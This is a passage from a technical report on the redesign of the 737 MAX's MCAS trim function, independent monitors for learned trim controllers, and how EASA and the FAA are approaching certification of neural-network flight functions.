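| Largest tolerable mistrim | 4.8° | 1.6° |
| Travel during the delay | 0.54° | 0.54° |
| Authority limit | 4.26° | 1.06° |

At high speed, the column becomes too heavy to pull long before the elevator reaches its stop. E should therefore be the deflection a pilot can hold for as long as necessary, which may be much less than the elevator's full travel.

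With these figures, one MCAS command of 2.5 degrees stays within the low-speed limit, but a second without correction brings the total to 5 degrees and exceeds it. The same is true of 0.6-degree commands at high speed. On this rough calculation, repeated commands were the main problem with the original design, and Boeing could reasonably keep the 2.5-degree maximum once it had eliminated them.

The delay matters most at high speed. A stabiliser moving at 0.27 degrees a second uses up the whole 1.6 degrees in about six seconds, so if a pilot takes that long to stop it, the formula leaves no authority. Boeing's test pilot once took more than ten seconds, so at high speed something automatic has to stop the movement.

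The other inputs are uncertain too. The elevator is less effective at large deflections, and if k were 3 instead of 2.5, the high-speed limit would fall from 1.06 to 0.79 degrees. Any existing mistrim must also be subtracted from the limit. The MAX's limit is measured from where the stabiliser was at the first activation, which may not have been the balanced position. If the aircraft in the table was already one degree out of trim nose-down, the function could safely add 3.26 degrees at low speed but only 0.06 at high speed. A designer could measure from the balanced position instead, but the computer would then have to estimate that position from speed, weight and loading, and the estimate could be wrong.

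A single limit for all speeds would have to be the smallest one, 1.06 degrees, which might be too little for the function to work at low speed. A limit that varies with speed avoids this problem but depends on a correct airspeed reading. On Ethiopian 302, the false angle-of-attack reading also corrupted the left airspeed. If a similar fault made the airspeed read too low, the limit could allow 4.26 degrees when only 1.06 was safe. Using the higher of two airspeed readings would reduce this risk.

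### Checking the flight control computers

Software in the flight control computers compares the vane readings and enforces the limits, so a fault inside a computer could bypass all of these protections. During certification tests of an earlier version of the new software, engineers simulated two very unlikely faults of this kind, in the processor and memory. The stabiliser moved nose-down in a way that the FAA office overseeing Boeing found unacceptable. According to the FAA's advisory board, Boeing then reclassified the faults as catastrophic and added a check between the two computers.

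One computer normally commands the trim while the other stands by. Each calculates what the trim command should be and compares it with the commands both are sending. If one computer finds that the other's commands have been wrong for a total of one second, it blocks them and takes over speed trim. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser would move 0.27 degrees in that time, well within even the high-speed limit in the table. The computers also test the blocking switches at power-up and after every landing, so a broken switch should not go unnoticed for many flights. The comparison does not run during some autopilot operations, such as when both autopilot channels are working together.

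For this comparison, the standby computer uses the same data as the computer in command. If it used its own, small differences between sensors could look like faults. A similar problem turned on a stabiliser warning light during Boeing's development flights, because the computers had received different data. Boeing revised the software. To reduce false alarms, it also made the standby computer use the elevator commands from the computer in command directly. It then had to add another monitor to check those commands.

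Because the computers share data in this way, a false vane reading would lead both to the same wrong command, and the cross-check would not detect the error. The cross-check protects only against faults in the computers, so the vane comparison has to deal with faults in the data.

### What the pilot can still override

The pilot can still stop MCAS with the thumb switches or the cutout switches, but not by pulling back on the column. The limits on when MCAS activates and how far it can move the stabiliser must therefore provide the protection that the column cutout gives against most other trim faults.

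The FAA's advisory board also considered whether the MAX should return to the older cutout layout, which could cut out automatic trim and leave the thumb switches working. The board recommended no change because separate switches would serve no purpose under the current checklists. That is true, but Boeing could have rewritten the checklists to use them, which would have let a crew like Ethiopian 302's isolate MCAS and keep electric trim. The board's better argument is that the new MCAS should no longer create a mistrim large enough for this to matter.

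A switch that isolates only the new trim function would be useful, particularly if the function is learned, because pilots might find its faults hard to recognise. A crew with doubts could switch off the function and still use the trim motor.

Boeing's figures showed that turning the trim wheel could take more than 50 pounds of force within the aircraft's normal and operational range, and no regulation sets a maximum. The board later accepted Boeing's evidence that pilots would not need exceptional strength. EASA also found the forces acceptable, but it based that finding on the new monitoring as well as the revised procedures and training. If the automatic limits failed and the mistrim became large, the forces might no longer be acceptable.

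### EASA's reservations and the replies

EASA cleared the MAX to fly in January 2021 but remained concerned about how much the aircraft depended on two vanes. Its executive director had asked Boeing to add a "synthetic sensor", according to AIN's *EASA Chief Expresses Satisfaction with 737 Max Changes* (2020). This software estimates the angle of attack from other measurements and could settle a disagreement between the vanes. Boeing agreed to make the angle-of-attack data more reliable on a later model, the 737-10, and then to fit the improvement to MAX aircraft already in service. In a statement quoted in AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021), EASA said Boeing had committed to further work "at our insistence".

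EASA did not treat the lack of this improvement as an unsafe condition. That seems reasonable for the trim, since one bad vane can no longer cause a runaway. The improvement matters more for the crew's workload, because a bad vane can still set off the stick shaker and make the airspeed readings unreliable. In simulator tests, EASA found the workload of the original unreliable-airspeed procedure excessive. The revised European procedure lets pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling its circuit breaker. *AD 2021-0039* (2021), EASA's directive for the return to service, includes coloured caps for the breakers.

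The FAA's advisory board was more cautious about the circuit breakers. It thought that pulling one would be appropriate only if tests with pilots showed that the false warning interfered with safe flight, because pulling it could have unintended consequences. EASA's workload results partly meet that condition. But a pilot who pulls the wrong breaker, or pulls one when the warning is genuine, loses a real stall warning.

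The Senate Commerce Committee's *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned paper on a US Senate website, objects that the redesign uses procedures and training where the latest alerting rule would require design changes. EASA's report partly supports this. It found several weaknesses in the alerting system, which Boeing could keep because the rules let some systems from an older model meet older standards. In reply, EASA cited the previous generation's long service without evidence of an unsafe condition, and new procedures for handling alerts. It also required a full study of the alerting system within 12 months. The service record is weaker evidence than it looks, because pilots of the previous generation never had to deal with MCAS.

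EASA added its own limits where it found Boeing's evidence insufficient. It prohibited a type of approach requiring very precise navigation, because simulator tests with failed air data sensors did not fully support it. It also raised the minimum height for using the autopilot, assuming that pilots need one second, rather than half a second, to recognise a fault. The software is still the same in Europe and the United States, according to Engineering News' *European Union aviation regulator has cleared Boeing 737 MAX* (2021).

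### A trigger that no document states

The MCAS redesign depends on written values, which engineers can test from both sides. They can set the vanes 5.4 degrees apart and check that MCAS still works, then 5.6 degrees apart and check that it switches off. A learned function also has a boundary between the conditions in which it trims and those in which it does not, but nobody has written it down. This boundary is a surface in the space of the function's inputs, and it may shift when engineers retrain the network. The network may also trim for no good reason in small regions of that space, far from the main boundary.

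Engineers can map the boundary by running the network on a grid of inputs. With 50 values per input, a grid for five inputs has about 312 million points, which a computer can handle, but a grid for ten inputs has almost 10¹⁷, which is impractical. Any grid leaves gaps between its points, although formal proofs about networks can cover some of them.

A simpler approach is to restrict the learned trigger with written rules. For example, a separate device could block the network's trim commands unless the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and both angle-of-attack vanes read above a stated angle. The network then could not move the stabiliser in level cruise at a normal angle of attack, whatever it had learned. Engineers can test these rules in the same way as the MCAS thresholds, and still use the network to control trim when the rules allow it.

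The gate will also block some correct commands, which reduces the benefit of a learned function. This hardly matters for a function with a narrow purpose, such as MCAS. A learned function that trimmed throughout the flight would need the gate open nearly all the time, so the authority limit would have to provide most of the protection.

The authority limit works the same way for a learned function as for a fixed rule. In the high-speed example, if the limit is 1.06 degrees and the motor stops within two seconds, the mistrim cannot exceed 1.6 degrees from a balanced start, whatever the network commands. But the network could trim back and forth within its limit, making the column heavier and lighter for no apparent reason. Also limiting how often it may reverse direction, or its total travel per minute, would deal with this.

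### An independent monitor with a simple fallback

Control engineers have a general arrangement for using a complex controller that they cannot fully verify. In the Simplex architecture, as Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, describe it, a verified backup controller overrides unsafe actions. ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems, uses the same idea under the name run-time assurance. For a learned trim function, it could work as follows:

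1. **Input check.** The monitor compares the two vanes and the airspeeds, and checks that the aircraft is within the function's operational design domain.
2. **Command check.** It takes the stabiliser's present position and adds the movement that could occur before the motor stops. The result has to stay within the authority limit.
3. **Switch.** If either check fails, a switch disconnects the network from the motor and connects the fallback. It stays that way for the rest of the flight, so that control does not alternate between the two.
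4. **Recovery.** The fallback puts the stabiliser in a safe state, and an alert tells the crew that the function is off.

The simplest fallback is to stop the stabiliser where it is, as the redesigned MCAS does when it reaches its movement limit. Stopping leaves the crew with whatever mistrim has built up, so it is safe only if the limit has kept that mistrim manageable. The fallback could instead return the stabiliser slowly to where it was before the network acted. That would give the crew less to correct, but it would move the trim while they were trying to understand an alert, and the old position might no longer suit the speed. For a small authority such as 1.06 degrees, stopping is probably better.

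The monitor can also modify a command instead of rejecting it. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes US Air Force research that put such a monitor between a neural network and a simulated satellite. The monitor passed safe commands through and changed unsafe ones, enforcing 14 safety constraints at once. The researchers used switching for constraints that did not suit this method, such as fuel use. A trim monitor could likewise shorten a command that would exceed the limit. This would be smoother than switching off, but it could hide a faulty network from the crew and mechanics unless the monitor recorded every change.

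#### Why the monitor needs the higher assurance level

A cautious safety case assumes that the network could issue a dangerous command at any time, so safety depends on the monitor, the switch and the fallback. If an unlimited trim movement would be catastrophic, these three parts need level A development, and the network may be able to have a lower level. Developing the monitor only to level C would make little sense, because the safety case would still depend on the network, for which level A is hard to achieve.

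Level A is feasible for the monitor because the monitor can be very simple. Comparing the stabiliser's position with a table of limits takes a few lines of code, and engineers can test every line. On the MAX, Boeing and its supplier developed the flight control software, including the new checks, to level A.

The more often the network issues dangerous commands, the more reliable the monitor must be. To meet the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for catastrophic failures, the monitor may miss only one dangerous command in a million if the network issues one every 1,000 hours, and only one in a billion if it issues one every hour.

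In satellite simulations, Hobbs and colleagues found that networks trained with a monitor in place came to depend on it in risky situations, unless training penalised each intervention. A learned trim function trained inside its authority limit could plausibly develop the same dependence and push against the limit on ordinary flights. Engineers should therefore also test the network with the monitor disconnected, to see how often it would exceed the limit by itself.

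#### Switching too late

The monitor has to act while the fallback can still keep the aircraft safe. Henzinger and colleagues give an exact timing condition for their own monitor. If that monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the safety mechanism needs h seconds to work, each check has to look 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish within ε seconds. The 2ε covers the time spent on one check and the wait for the result of the next.

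A trim monitor that checks every half-second, with a motor that takes one second to stop, needs a look-ahead of two seconds, which is the delay in the authority table. At 0.27 degrees a second, the stabiliser moves 0.54 degrees in that time. If the computer could check only every two seconds, the look-ahead would have to be five seconds. The stabiliser could move 1.35 degrees in that time, leaving an authority of only 0.25 degrees at high speed.

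The guarantee also assumes that the monitor's prediction includes everything the system might do in that time. Henzinger and colleagues tested their method on a simulated satellite approaching another. A satellite's motion is easier to predict than that of an aircraft near the stall or with ice on its tail. A trim monitor that checks only the stabiliser's position avoids much of this difficulty, because the motor's maximum speed is well known.

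#### Switching when nothing is wrong

A monitor that is too sensitive creates its own hazards, because each unnecessary switch gives the crew an alert and a trim task, possibly at a bad moment. At one unnecessary switch per 1,000 flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have 3,000 unnecessary switches a year. Pilots might stop taking the alert seriously, and the manufacturer might come under pressure to relax the monitor, as Airbus did with the trim warning sound that the Nagoya crew lacked.

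Comparing two computers' commands, which worked for the MAX, would work less well for a learned function. Two healthy computers that follow the same rule and use the same data should produce the same command, so any lasting difference suggests a fault. A network and a simple fallback rule would often produce different commands when both were acceptable, since engineers would have little reason to use a network that always matched the rule. A monitor that allowed for large differences would miss real errors, while one that did not would constantly switch to the fallback. The monitor could instead check whether the network's command stays within safe limits, without deciding which command is better.

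#### When a bad sensor misleads both

A monitor gives little protection if it relies on the same false reading as the function it checks. On the accident flights, a monitor that used the faulty vane to decide whether nose-down trim was justified would have approved every MCAS command, even if it ran on a separate processor with level A software.

The monitor therefore needs at least one check that does not use the suspect sensor. The stabiliser's position is a good choice, because the risk depends directly on how far the stabiliser has moved. The MAX's limit on total movement works this way. If both vanes were wrong together, a false angle of attack could still start MCAS, but it could not change the measured stabiliser position. A position sensor can fail too, so the monitor would need two and would have to stop the trim if they disagreed.

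## Certification evidence for a learned function

A monitor and an authority limit reduce the harm that a learned trim function can do, but the manufacturer still has to convince a regulator that the function itself works. For a fixed-rule function, the manufacturer does this with documents and tests that trace every line of software to a written requirement. Training sets the numbers that determine a neural network's behaviour, so the manufacturer cannot trace them to requirements in the same way. Regulators are developing substitutes for this evidence that rely mainly on the training data and on tests with inputs not used in training.

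### From a written requirement to tested code

Two standards cover most of the work on a fixed-rule function, ARP4754B for the development of aircraft systems and DO-178C for their software. To limit a single trim command to 2.5 degrees, for example, engineers write the limit as a system requirement under ARP4754B and use the safety assessment to check that it is correct and complete. Under DO-178C, software engineers split it into more detailed requirements, such as how the computer measures the movement and what it does if the measurement is missing, then design the program and write the code. They must be able to trace every requirement to code and a test, and every piece of code back to a requirement.

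Testers write the tests from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the code run during testing, which is called structural coverage. At level C, every statement has to run at least once. At level B, every decision must also come out both true and false. At level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. A trigger such as "flaps up, autopilot off and angle of attack above the threshold" therefore needs at least four tests at level A, one with all three conditions true and three with a different condition false in each.

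If some code has not run after testers have covered every requirement, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. Structural coverage is therefore a good way to find unintended behaviour in written software.

Testing software against its requirements does not show whether those requirements are dangerous. The original MCAS was supposed to trim again five seconds after the pilot released the thumb switches, so a test of that behaviour would have passed. Engineers can catch such a mistake when they check the requirements under ARP4754B, but only if the hazard assessment is sound. The evidence for learned functions should be compared with how well these checks work in practice, including their failures.

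### Structural coverage of a neural network

A small trim network might have five inputs, two layers of 50 neurons and one output, the trim command. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by a set of weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Such a network has 2,901 weights and constants, but the program that runs it is short because the same few lines of code calculate every neuron's output.

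Any input runs all of those lines. Some neurons will usually have a positive sum and others a negative one, so a single test can also cover both outcomes of the only real decision in the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, also note in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that one test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. A network that trimmed the wrong way at high speed would reach full coverage as easily as a good one, since the two could run identical code and differ only in their weights.

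Testing every combination of active and inactive neurons would be a closer equivalent of testing every branch. The 50 neurons in the first layer can divide the space of five inputs into up to 2,369,936 regions, each with its own linear formula, and the second layer divides these further. A computer could test one point in each of several million regions, but no requirement corresponds to a region, and each test would show only that the command was acceptable at that point.

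Tracing code to requirements fails for the same reason. An engineer can trace the multiplication routine to the requirement that the software run the network, but can't trace any particular weight to the 2.5-degree limit.

### Learning assurance for a trim network

EASA's approach is learning assurance, which is planned evidence that the developers have found and corrected errors in the data and training, and that the trained model meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, including on inputs that were not in its training data. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements down one side and verification up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V for data, training and checking the model, which makes a W. The safety assessment of the whole system stays largely the same.

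EASA develops its objectives in a series of concept papers, which show applicants what to expect but are not binding. The second, published in March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The table applies several of its objectives, as Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise them, to an imaginary trim network.

| Objective | What developers have to do | Example for trim |
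|---|---|---|
| Data quality (DM-07, DM-08) | Set quality requirements for the data and check the data against them | Include every relevant combination of speed, weight, balance and angle of attack |
| Performance (LM-02, LM-05) | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data | Count commands within 0.1 degrees of the correct one, in manoeuvres kept out of training |
| Training environment (LM-03) | Identify the training tools, and qualify them if the evidence relies on them | Fix the versions of the simulator and training program |
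| Generalisation (LM-04) | Put a number on how well performance will carry over to new inputs | Calculate an upper limit on the rate of wrong commands |
| Conversion (LM-06) | Show that adapting the model to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it | Compare the commands before and after conversion |

#### The domain and the data

Developers define the operational design domain first, because it determines what data they need. For a trim network, the domain might be manual flight with the flaps up, no ice, both angle-of-attack vanes in agreement and a stated range of speeds and weights. According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of EASA's latest concept paper, EASA treats the declared domain as a proxy for traceability. Developers cannot show which rule produced a command, so they show that the command occurred in conditions the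 network was built to handle. This is weaker evidence than tracing the command to a rule, because a command can still be wrong inside the domain.

Suppose the developers divide the domain into 8 bands of speed, 6 of altitude, 5 of weight, 5 of balance and 10 of angle of attack. That makes 12,000 combinations, or 240,000 samples at 20 per combination. Some combinations are physically impossible. Collecting data near the stall in flight is slow and risky, so much of the data would have to come from a simulator. Airflow near the stall is particularly hard to model, and the network would learn any errors in the simulation.

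Even a full grid does not prove that the data are complete, because it leaves out gusts, the pilot's inputs and anything else the developers overlooked. In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all needed careful expert interpretation, but the researchers still found them useful for organising an assessment.

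One test case was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, in which a network has to reproduce a set of lookup tables. It resembles trim more than the speech and image test cases do, because its inputs are a small set of numbers. But the tables supply correct answers to compare with the network's output, whereas developers of a trim network would have to produce those answers themselves.

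A function that only keeps the aircraft in balance could learn from stabiliser angles that engineers have calculated. A function that makes the column heavier near the stall would need examples of the right stabiliser movement, so engineers would first have to decide how heavy the column should be. If these angles or movements are calculated wrongly, the same error enters both the training and the test data, and the network passes its tests even when the two sets are independent. Such an error is the closest equivalent, in a learned function, to a dangerous requirement.

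#### Robustness and conversion

EASA's objectives also cover robustness to noise and unusual inputs. The 737 MAX compares its two angle-of-attack vanes and accepts differences of up to 5.5 degrees. A trim network behind the same comparison would have to give acceptable commands for any sensor error within that range. Developers could rely on the comparison to catch larger disagreements, but they would still have to address errors that affect both vanes equally, because the comparison can't detect them.

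Networks are usually trained on powerful computers, but the computer on the aircraft may store numbers less precisely. If it stored a stabiliser command as one of 256 values across a 17-degree range, neighbouring values would be about 0.07 degrees apart. That hardly matters for a single command, but rounding errors inside the network can build up from layer to layer. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that developers cannot check whether the installed model matches the trained one on a single piece of hardware or software, and have to check after integration.

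### A bound on the average error

The simplest way to put a number on generalisation is to freeze the network, test it on new samples and apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. Count a command as wrong if it is more than 0.1 degrees from the correct one. Let p be the true share of wrong commands and q the share found in n independent samples. Then:

Probability that q and p differ by at least e ≤ 2 × exp(−2ne²)

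Here e is the margin of error. If the testers accept a probability d that the true share lies outside that margin, they set the right-hand side equal to d and solve for n:

n = ln(2/d)/(2e²)

For a margin of one percentage point (e = 0.01) and 95 per cent confidence (d = 0.05), ln(40) is about 3.689 and 2e² is 0.0002, so the testers need about 18,450 samples. If the network gets 200 of them wrong, the measured error rate is about 1.1 per cent, and the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is between about 0.1 and 2.1 per cent.

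Halving the margin takes four times as many samples. The testers also have to choose the network before they see the results. If they try 100 networks on the same samples and keep the best, the 5 per cent risk has to cover all 100, which raises the requirement to about 41,500 samples.

Developers can also calculate bounds from the training data, but these must allow for every network that training could have produced, and for large networks they are often too loose to be useful. Galibert and colleagues warn that some of the measures behind such bounds correlate negatively with generalisation, so a network that scores better on one of them could perform worse on new data.

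#### What the average hides

The formula limits the average error over all samples, but a trim function may matter most in rare conditions. Boeing assumed a probability of 10⁻³ that a 737 MAX would be outside its normal range of flight. At that rate, 18,450 samples from ordinary flying would include about 18 from outside that range. Getting all 18 wrong would raise a network's measured error rate by only 0.1 percentage points.

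Testers can instead draw a full set of samples from each combination of conditions. With 12,000 combinations, that takes about 221 million samples, which is feasible only in simulation. If they accept no errors, about 300 samples per combination, or 3.6 million in total, are enough to show an error rate below 1 per cent. But with 95 per cent confidence in each result, the limit could still be wrong for as many as 600 combinations on average.

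The count also gives every wrong command the same weight, whether it is 0.2 degrees off or 2.5 degrees in the wrong direction. Developers could average the size of the errors instead, but many small errors and a few very large ones can have the same average.

The guarantee applies only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the test samples, so tests in a simulator support a claim only about flights in that simulator. The guarantee no longer applies if the aircraft picks up ice or a mechanic fits a vane at the wrong angle, unless the tests included such conditions at a realistic frequency. The samples must also be independent. A recorder that takes ten readings a second collects 18,450 in about 31 minutes, but successive readings are almost identical, so the testers need something closer to 18,450 separate manoeuvres.

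An error rate per command is also very different from a failure rate per flight hour. At one command a minute, an error rate of 1 per cent means 0.6 wrong commands an hour. If each had a major effect, that would be 60,000 times the limit of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Most would probably be harmless, but the formula does not identify which ones are. The formula provides good evidence of ordinary performance but cannot replace an authority limit.

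### Where the European rules stand

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes them as a response to the European Union's AI Act and a general framework that can later extend to more areas of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. A manufacturer planning a learned trim function therefore has no final rules to design to yet. In the meantime, EASA can use the concept papers to set conditions for individual projects.

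#### The ceiling on criticality

The proposed framework limits how critical a learned function may be and rules out learning in service. EASA, as quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, describes the second restriction as "preventing adaptive or continuous learning in safety-related AI systems". An adaptive trim function therefore could not be approved, even with little authority.

Accounts differ on how critical a learned function may be. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as initially accepting only applications whose learned parts contain no items (single pieces of hardware or software) at design assurance levels A or B. 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, an unofficial summary of the proposal, describes the exclusion as covering systems that could fail catastrophically.

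The difference matters for trim. A network whose worst failure was hazardous would normally need level B, so the limit on items would exclude it but the limit on catastrophic systems would not. A level C network inside a trim system that could cause a catastrophic runaway would satisfy the limit on items but might breach the limit on systems. A manufacturer relying on an independent monitor needs to know which version will be in the final rules.

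#### The industry standard

ED-324, called ARP6983 in the United States, is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for software. A joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE International, is writing it with regulators taking part. The draft the committee presented to the FAA in SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) goes no higher than level C and covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B.

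The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first US ballot and was aiming to publish in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

#### Reinforcement learning

Neither EASA's second concept paper nor the draft standard fully covers reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from a score rather than correct answers. The method suits flight control because engineers can often tell whether an aircraft flew well without knowing the ideal command at each moment. In June 2026, EASA released a proposed third issue of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems (EASA, 2026). The consultation ended on 12 August.

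By June 2027, EUROCAE plans to publish an analysis of what its standard would need to cover reinforcement learning. A trim network that learns from labelled examples could therefore be approved sooner than one that learns by trial and error, even if both perform equally well in flight.

### The FAA's case-by-case route

The FAA has started with individual projects. It agrees with the applicant on how to show that an unusual function meets existing regulations, and records the agreement in an issue paper. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance calls for new methods only where existing ones are clearly insufficient. It limits the first approvals to models that are frozen before use, and recommends starting with narrow functions of low criticality. Suggested places to gain experience include experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights.

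#### The Collins cruise-level network

The best-known project is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. The function is at level D because it only gives advice. Collins first sent the FAA a description of the network, its operational design domain, the training data and process, and the test results. The two then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA approved in an issue paper that applies to several equipment standards. Being a small part of a larger product did not exempt the network from any of the usual assurance requirements.

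This account presents the case as a model for others, and one of its three authors works for Collins. The case shows that the FAA will accept a neural network within its existing process, but it provides little evidence about trim. A poor altitude recommendation will usually waste some fuel, and the pilot has time to question it. Collins can also use the conventional calculation to get the correct answer for as many test cases as it wants, whereas a new trim function near the stall may have no comparable reference.

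#### Evidence about the finished network

The FAA is concerned that ED-324 concentrates on how developers produce a network and includes too little about the finished network. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for six characteristics of the finished network: precision, behaviour inside and outside its domain, expected error, statistical confidence, sensitivity to changes in inputs, and completeness of the data.

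Sensitivity would be particularly informative for trim. Suppose that raising the angle-of-attack reading by one degree usually changes the command by 0.1 degrees, but changes it by 2 degrees in one small part of the domain. The function would then have a trigger that no one specified, and a small sensor error could activate it. Good documentation of the training process would not necessarily reveal this.

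The FAA has a good point, since a careful process can still produce a bad network. But its error measurements depend on the quality of the test data, which EASA's data objectives address. A manufacturer would need both kinds of evidence for a trim function even if the two regulators did not require them. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research that ended in 2024, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such functions with confidence, including in autonomous flight control.

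### Which trim designs could be approved

EASA classifies AI systems by how they share work with people, separately from how severe their failures are. EASA (2026) describes the levels in a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific. Level 0 is background processing of information not linked to any decision, Level 1 is assistance to a person, Level 2 is automatic decisions or actions under human oversight, and Level 3 is operation with little or no human intervention in real time.

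A learned function that trims in manual flight would be at Level 2, because it moves the stabiliser by itself while the pilot oversees it and can override it. It would probably count as cooperation (Level 2A), since it helps the pilot towards the pilot's own goal. But oversight has to work in practice, and EASA warns in its paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". If the stabiliser could drift for two minutes before the pilot noticed, the function would be working much like a Level 3 system, and NPA 2025-07 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

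The table compares three possible designs. The assurance levels are estimates that a real hazard assessment would have to confirm.

| Design | EASA AI level | Assurance level for the network | Route to approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory: suggests a trim setting for the pilot to select | 1 | D or C, if a wrong suggestion is easy to catch | Open, and similar to the Collins case |
| Tightly limited: moves the stabiliser by up to about one degree, behind an independent monitor | 2 | C, if the regulator accepts the monitor | Possible but unproven |
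| Full authority: can move the stabiliser through its whole range | 2 or 3 | A | Closed in Europe for now, and unlikely in the United States |

An advisory function can still be hazardous. If a network suggested the stabiliser setting for take-off, pilots who had seen hundreds of good suggestions might stop checking them, and a bad setting can make the nose too heavy to lift. A conventional calculation could reject suggestions outside a safe band, which would make a low assurance level for the network much easier to justify. But if the conventional calculation is accurate enough to set the trim itself, the network adds little.

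The tightly limited design depends on a level A monitor, which allows a lower assurance level for the network. Under the usual ARP4754 rules, that level can be no lower than C, which is just within the ceiling on items. The effect of any error that stayed within the limit would also have to be no worse than major.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction merely because a learned component is part of a larger system. An independent monitor is a stronger argument for one, but EASA would still have to accept it for a flight control, and the limit on catastrophic systems that 120magl describes might rule out the design anyway. The manufacturer should settle this with EASA before training begins.

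The full-authority design fails under either account of the European ceiling, and the draft industry standard does not cover it. The FAA could consider it case by case, but its preference for narrow, low-criticality functions makes early approval unlikely. EASA's interest so far has also been in other uses. In late 2025, Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* listed uses such as detecting other aircraft, inspecting for damage and managing traffic flow, but no flight-control function.

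### Whether the ceiling is justified

The best argument for the ceiling is that structural coverage has no accepted replacement at levels A and B. Test hours alone are not enough, because showing that a network meets the limit for hazardous failures of 10⁻⁷ per hour takes about 30 million failure-free hours. A thousand computers simulating flight at ten times real speed could complete them in 125 days, but the simulator would have to reproduce events that happen once in ten million hours, and that would be hard to confirm.

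A fixed ceiling is also harder to weaken than a case-by-case judgement, because manufacturers under commercial pressure can usually find reasons why their own function deserves an exception. The ceiling encourages them to use a simple monitor and limit the function's authority, and both measures reduce the danger whether or not the network performs well.

The argument against the ceiling is that it depends on the severity of a failure and ignores how hard the network is to verify. A trim network with five inputs and 2,901 parameters is tiny compared with one that interprets camera images. Mathematical analysis might prove that the trim network's command stays within a stated limit throughout its domain, which testing cannot do. EASA is exploring such methods, but under the ceiling on items, even a complete proof would not be enough for a level B function.

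The ceiling may also exclude the functions that could save the most lives, because a system that helps in an emergency can usually do serious harm when it is wrong. According to mefby, the proposed third concept paper would let a function with a demonstrated overall safety benefit drop one assurance level, though never for the most catastrophic failures. If that reduction counted towards the ceiling, some level B functions could qualify. But the manufacturer would then have to estimate the benefit before the function had any service record, which is the kind of judgement a fixed limit is meant to avoid.

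Experience with learned functions below the ceiling may not help much in deciding when to raise it. Thousands of good altitude recommendations, for example, are weak evidence that a network can safely move the stabiliser. Experience with limited trim functions would be more informative, particularly if they recorded every command the monitor blocked.

The ceiling is reasonable for now, but it is only as reliable as the hazard assessment it depends on. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as major, which corresponds to level C. A learned trim function with the same authority and rating could have stayed within the ceiling on items even if it had no monitor. The ceiling also gives manufacturers a new reason to argue that a failure is only major, so regulators would need to examine those ratings more closely for learned functions, especially ratings that depend on a prompt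 response from the crew.

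## Testing a learned controller

A regulator that wanted to allow learned functions in more critical roles would need evidence to replace structural coverage, which provides almost no information about a neural network. Developers can run the network many times and count its errors, prove how it behaves over a range of inputs, or test it in flight. Counting errors gives a probability, but showing that the probability is very small takes an enormous number of hours. A proof covers every input in the range, but only for a property that has been stated mathematically. A flight tests the network on the real aircraft in real air, but usually for only a few minutes at a time.

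### Counting failure-free hours

Suppose a frozen network produces dangerous outputs at a constant average rate of r per hour, each independent of the others. The probability of seeing none in T hours is:

P(no failures) = exp(−rT)

To be 95 per cent confident that r is below a limit L, testers run the network for so long that a function exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

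exp(−LT) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05)/L ≈ 3/L

For the limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, this gives the 3 billion hours mentioned earlier. Allowing one failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. A function with a true rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times better than required, still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 3 billion hours and so failing the test that allows no failures.

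A thousand computers simulating flight at ten times real speed would take 34 years to run the test, but 100,000 would take about four months, so computing power is not the main obstacle. The hours count only for the network tested. If engineers retrain it, they have a different function and must start the test again, unless they can show that the change does not matter. Hours are even harder to add up for an adaptive function, because it changes during the test.

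*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that the regulator set an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. A statistical method called RoMA then estimates whether the network stays within that probability. RoMA makes many small random changes to one input and records the highest score the network gives any wrong answer each time. If these scores follow a normal distribution, a formula gives the probability of a wrong answer, even if the sample contained none. On small collision-avoidance networks, RoMA's estimates were within 1 per cent of an exact calculation and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculation took hours.

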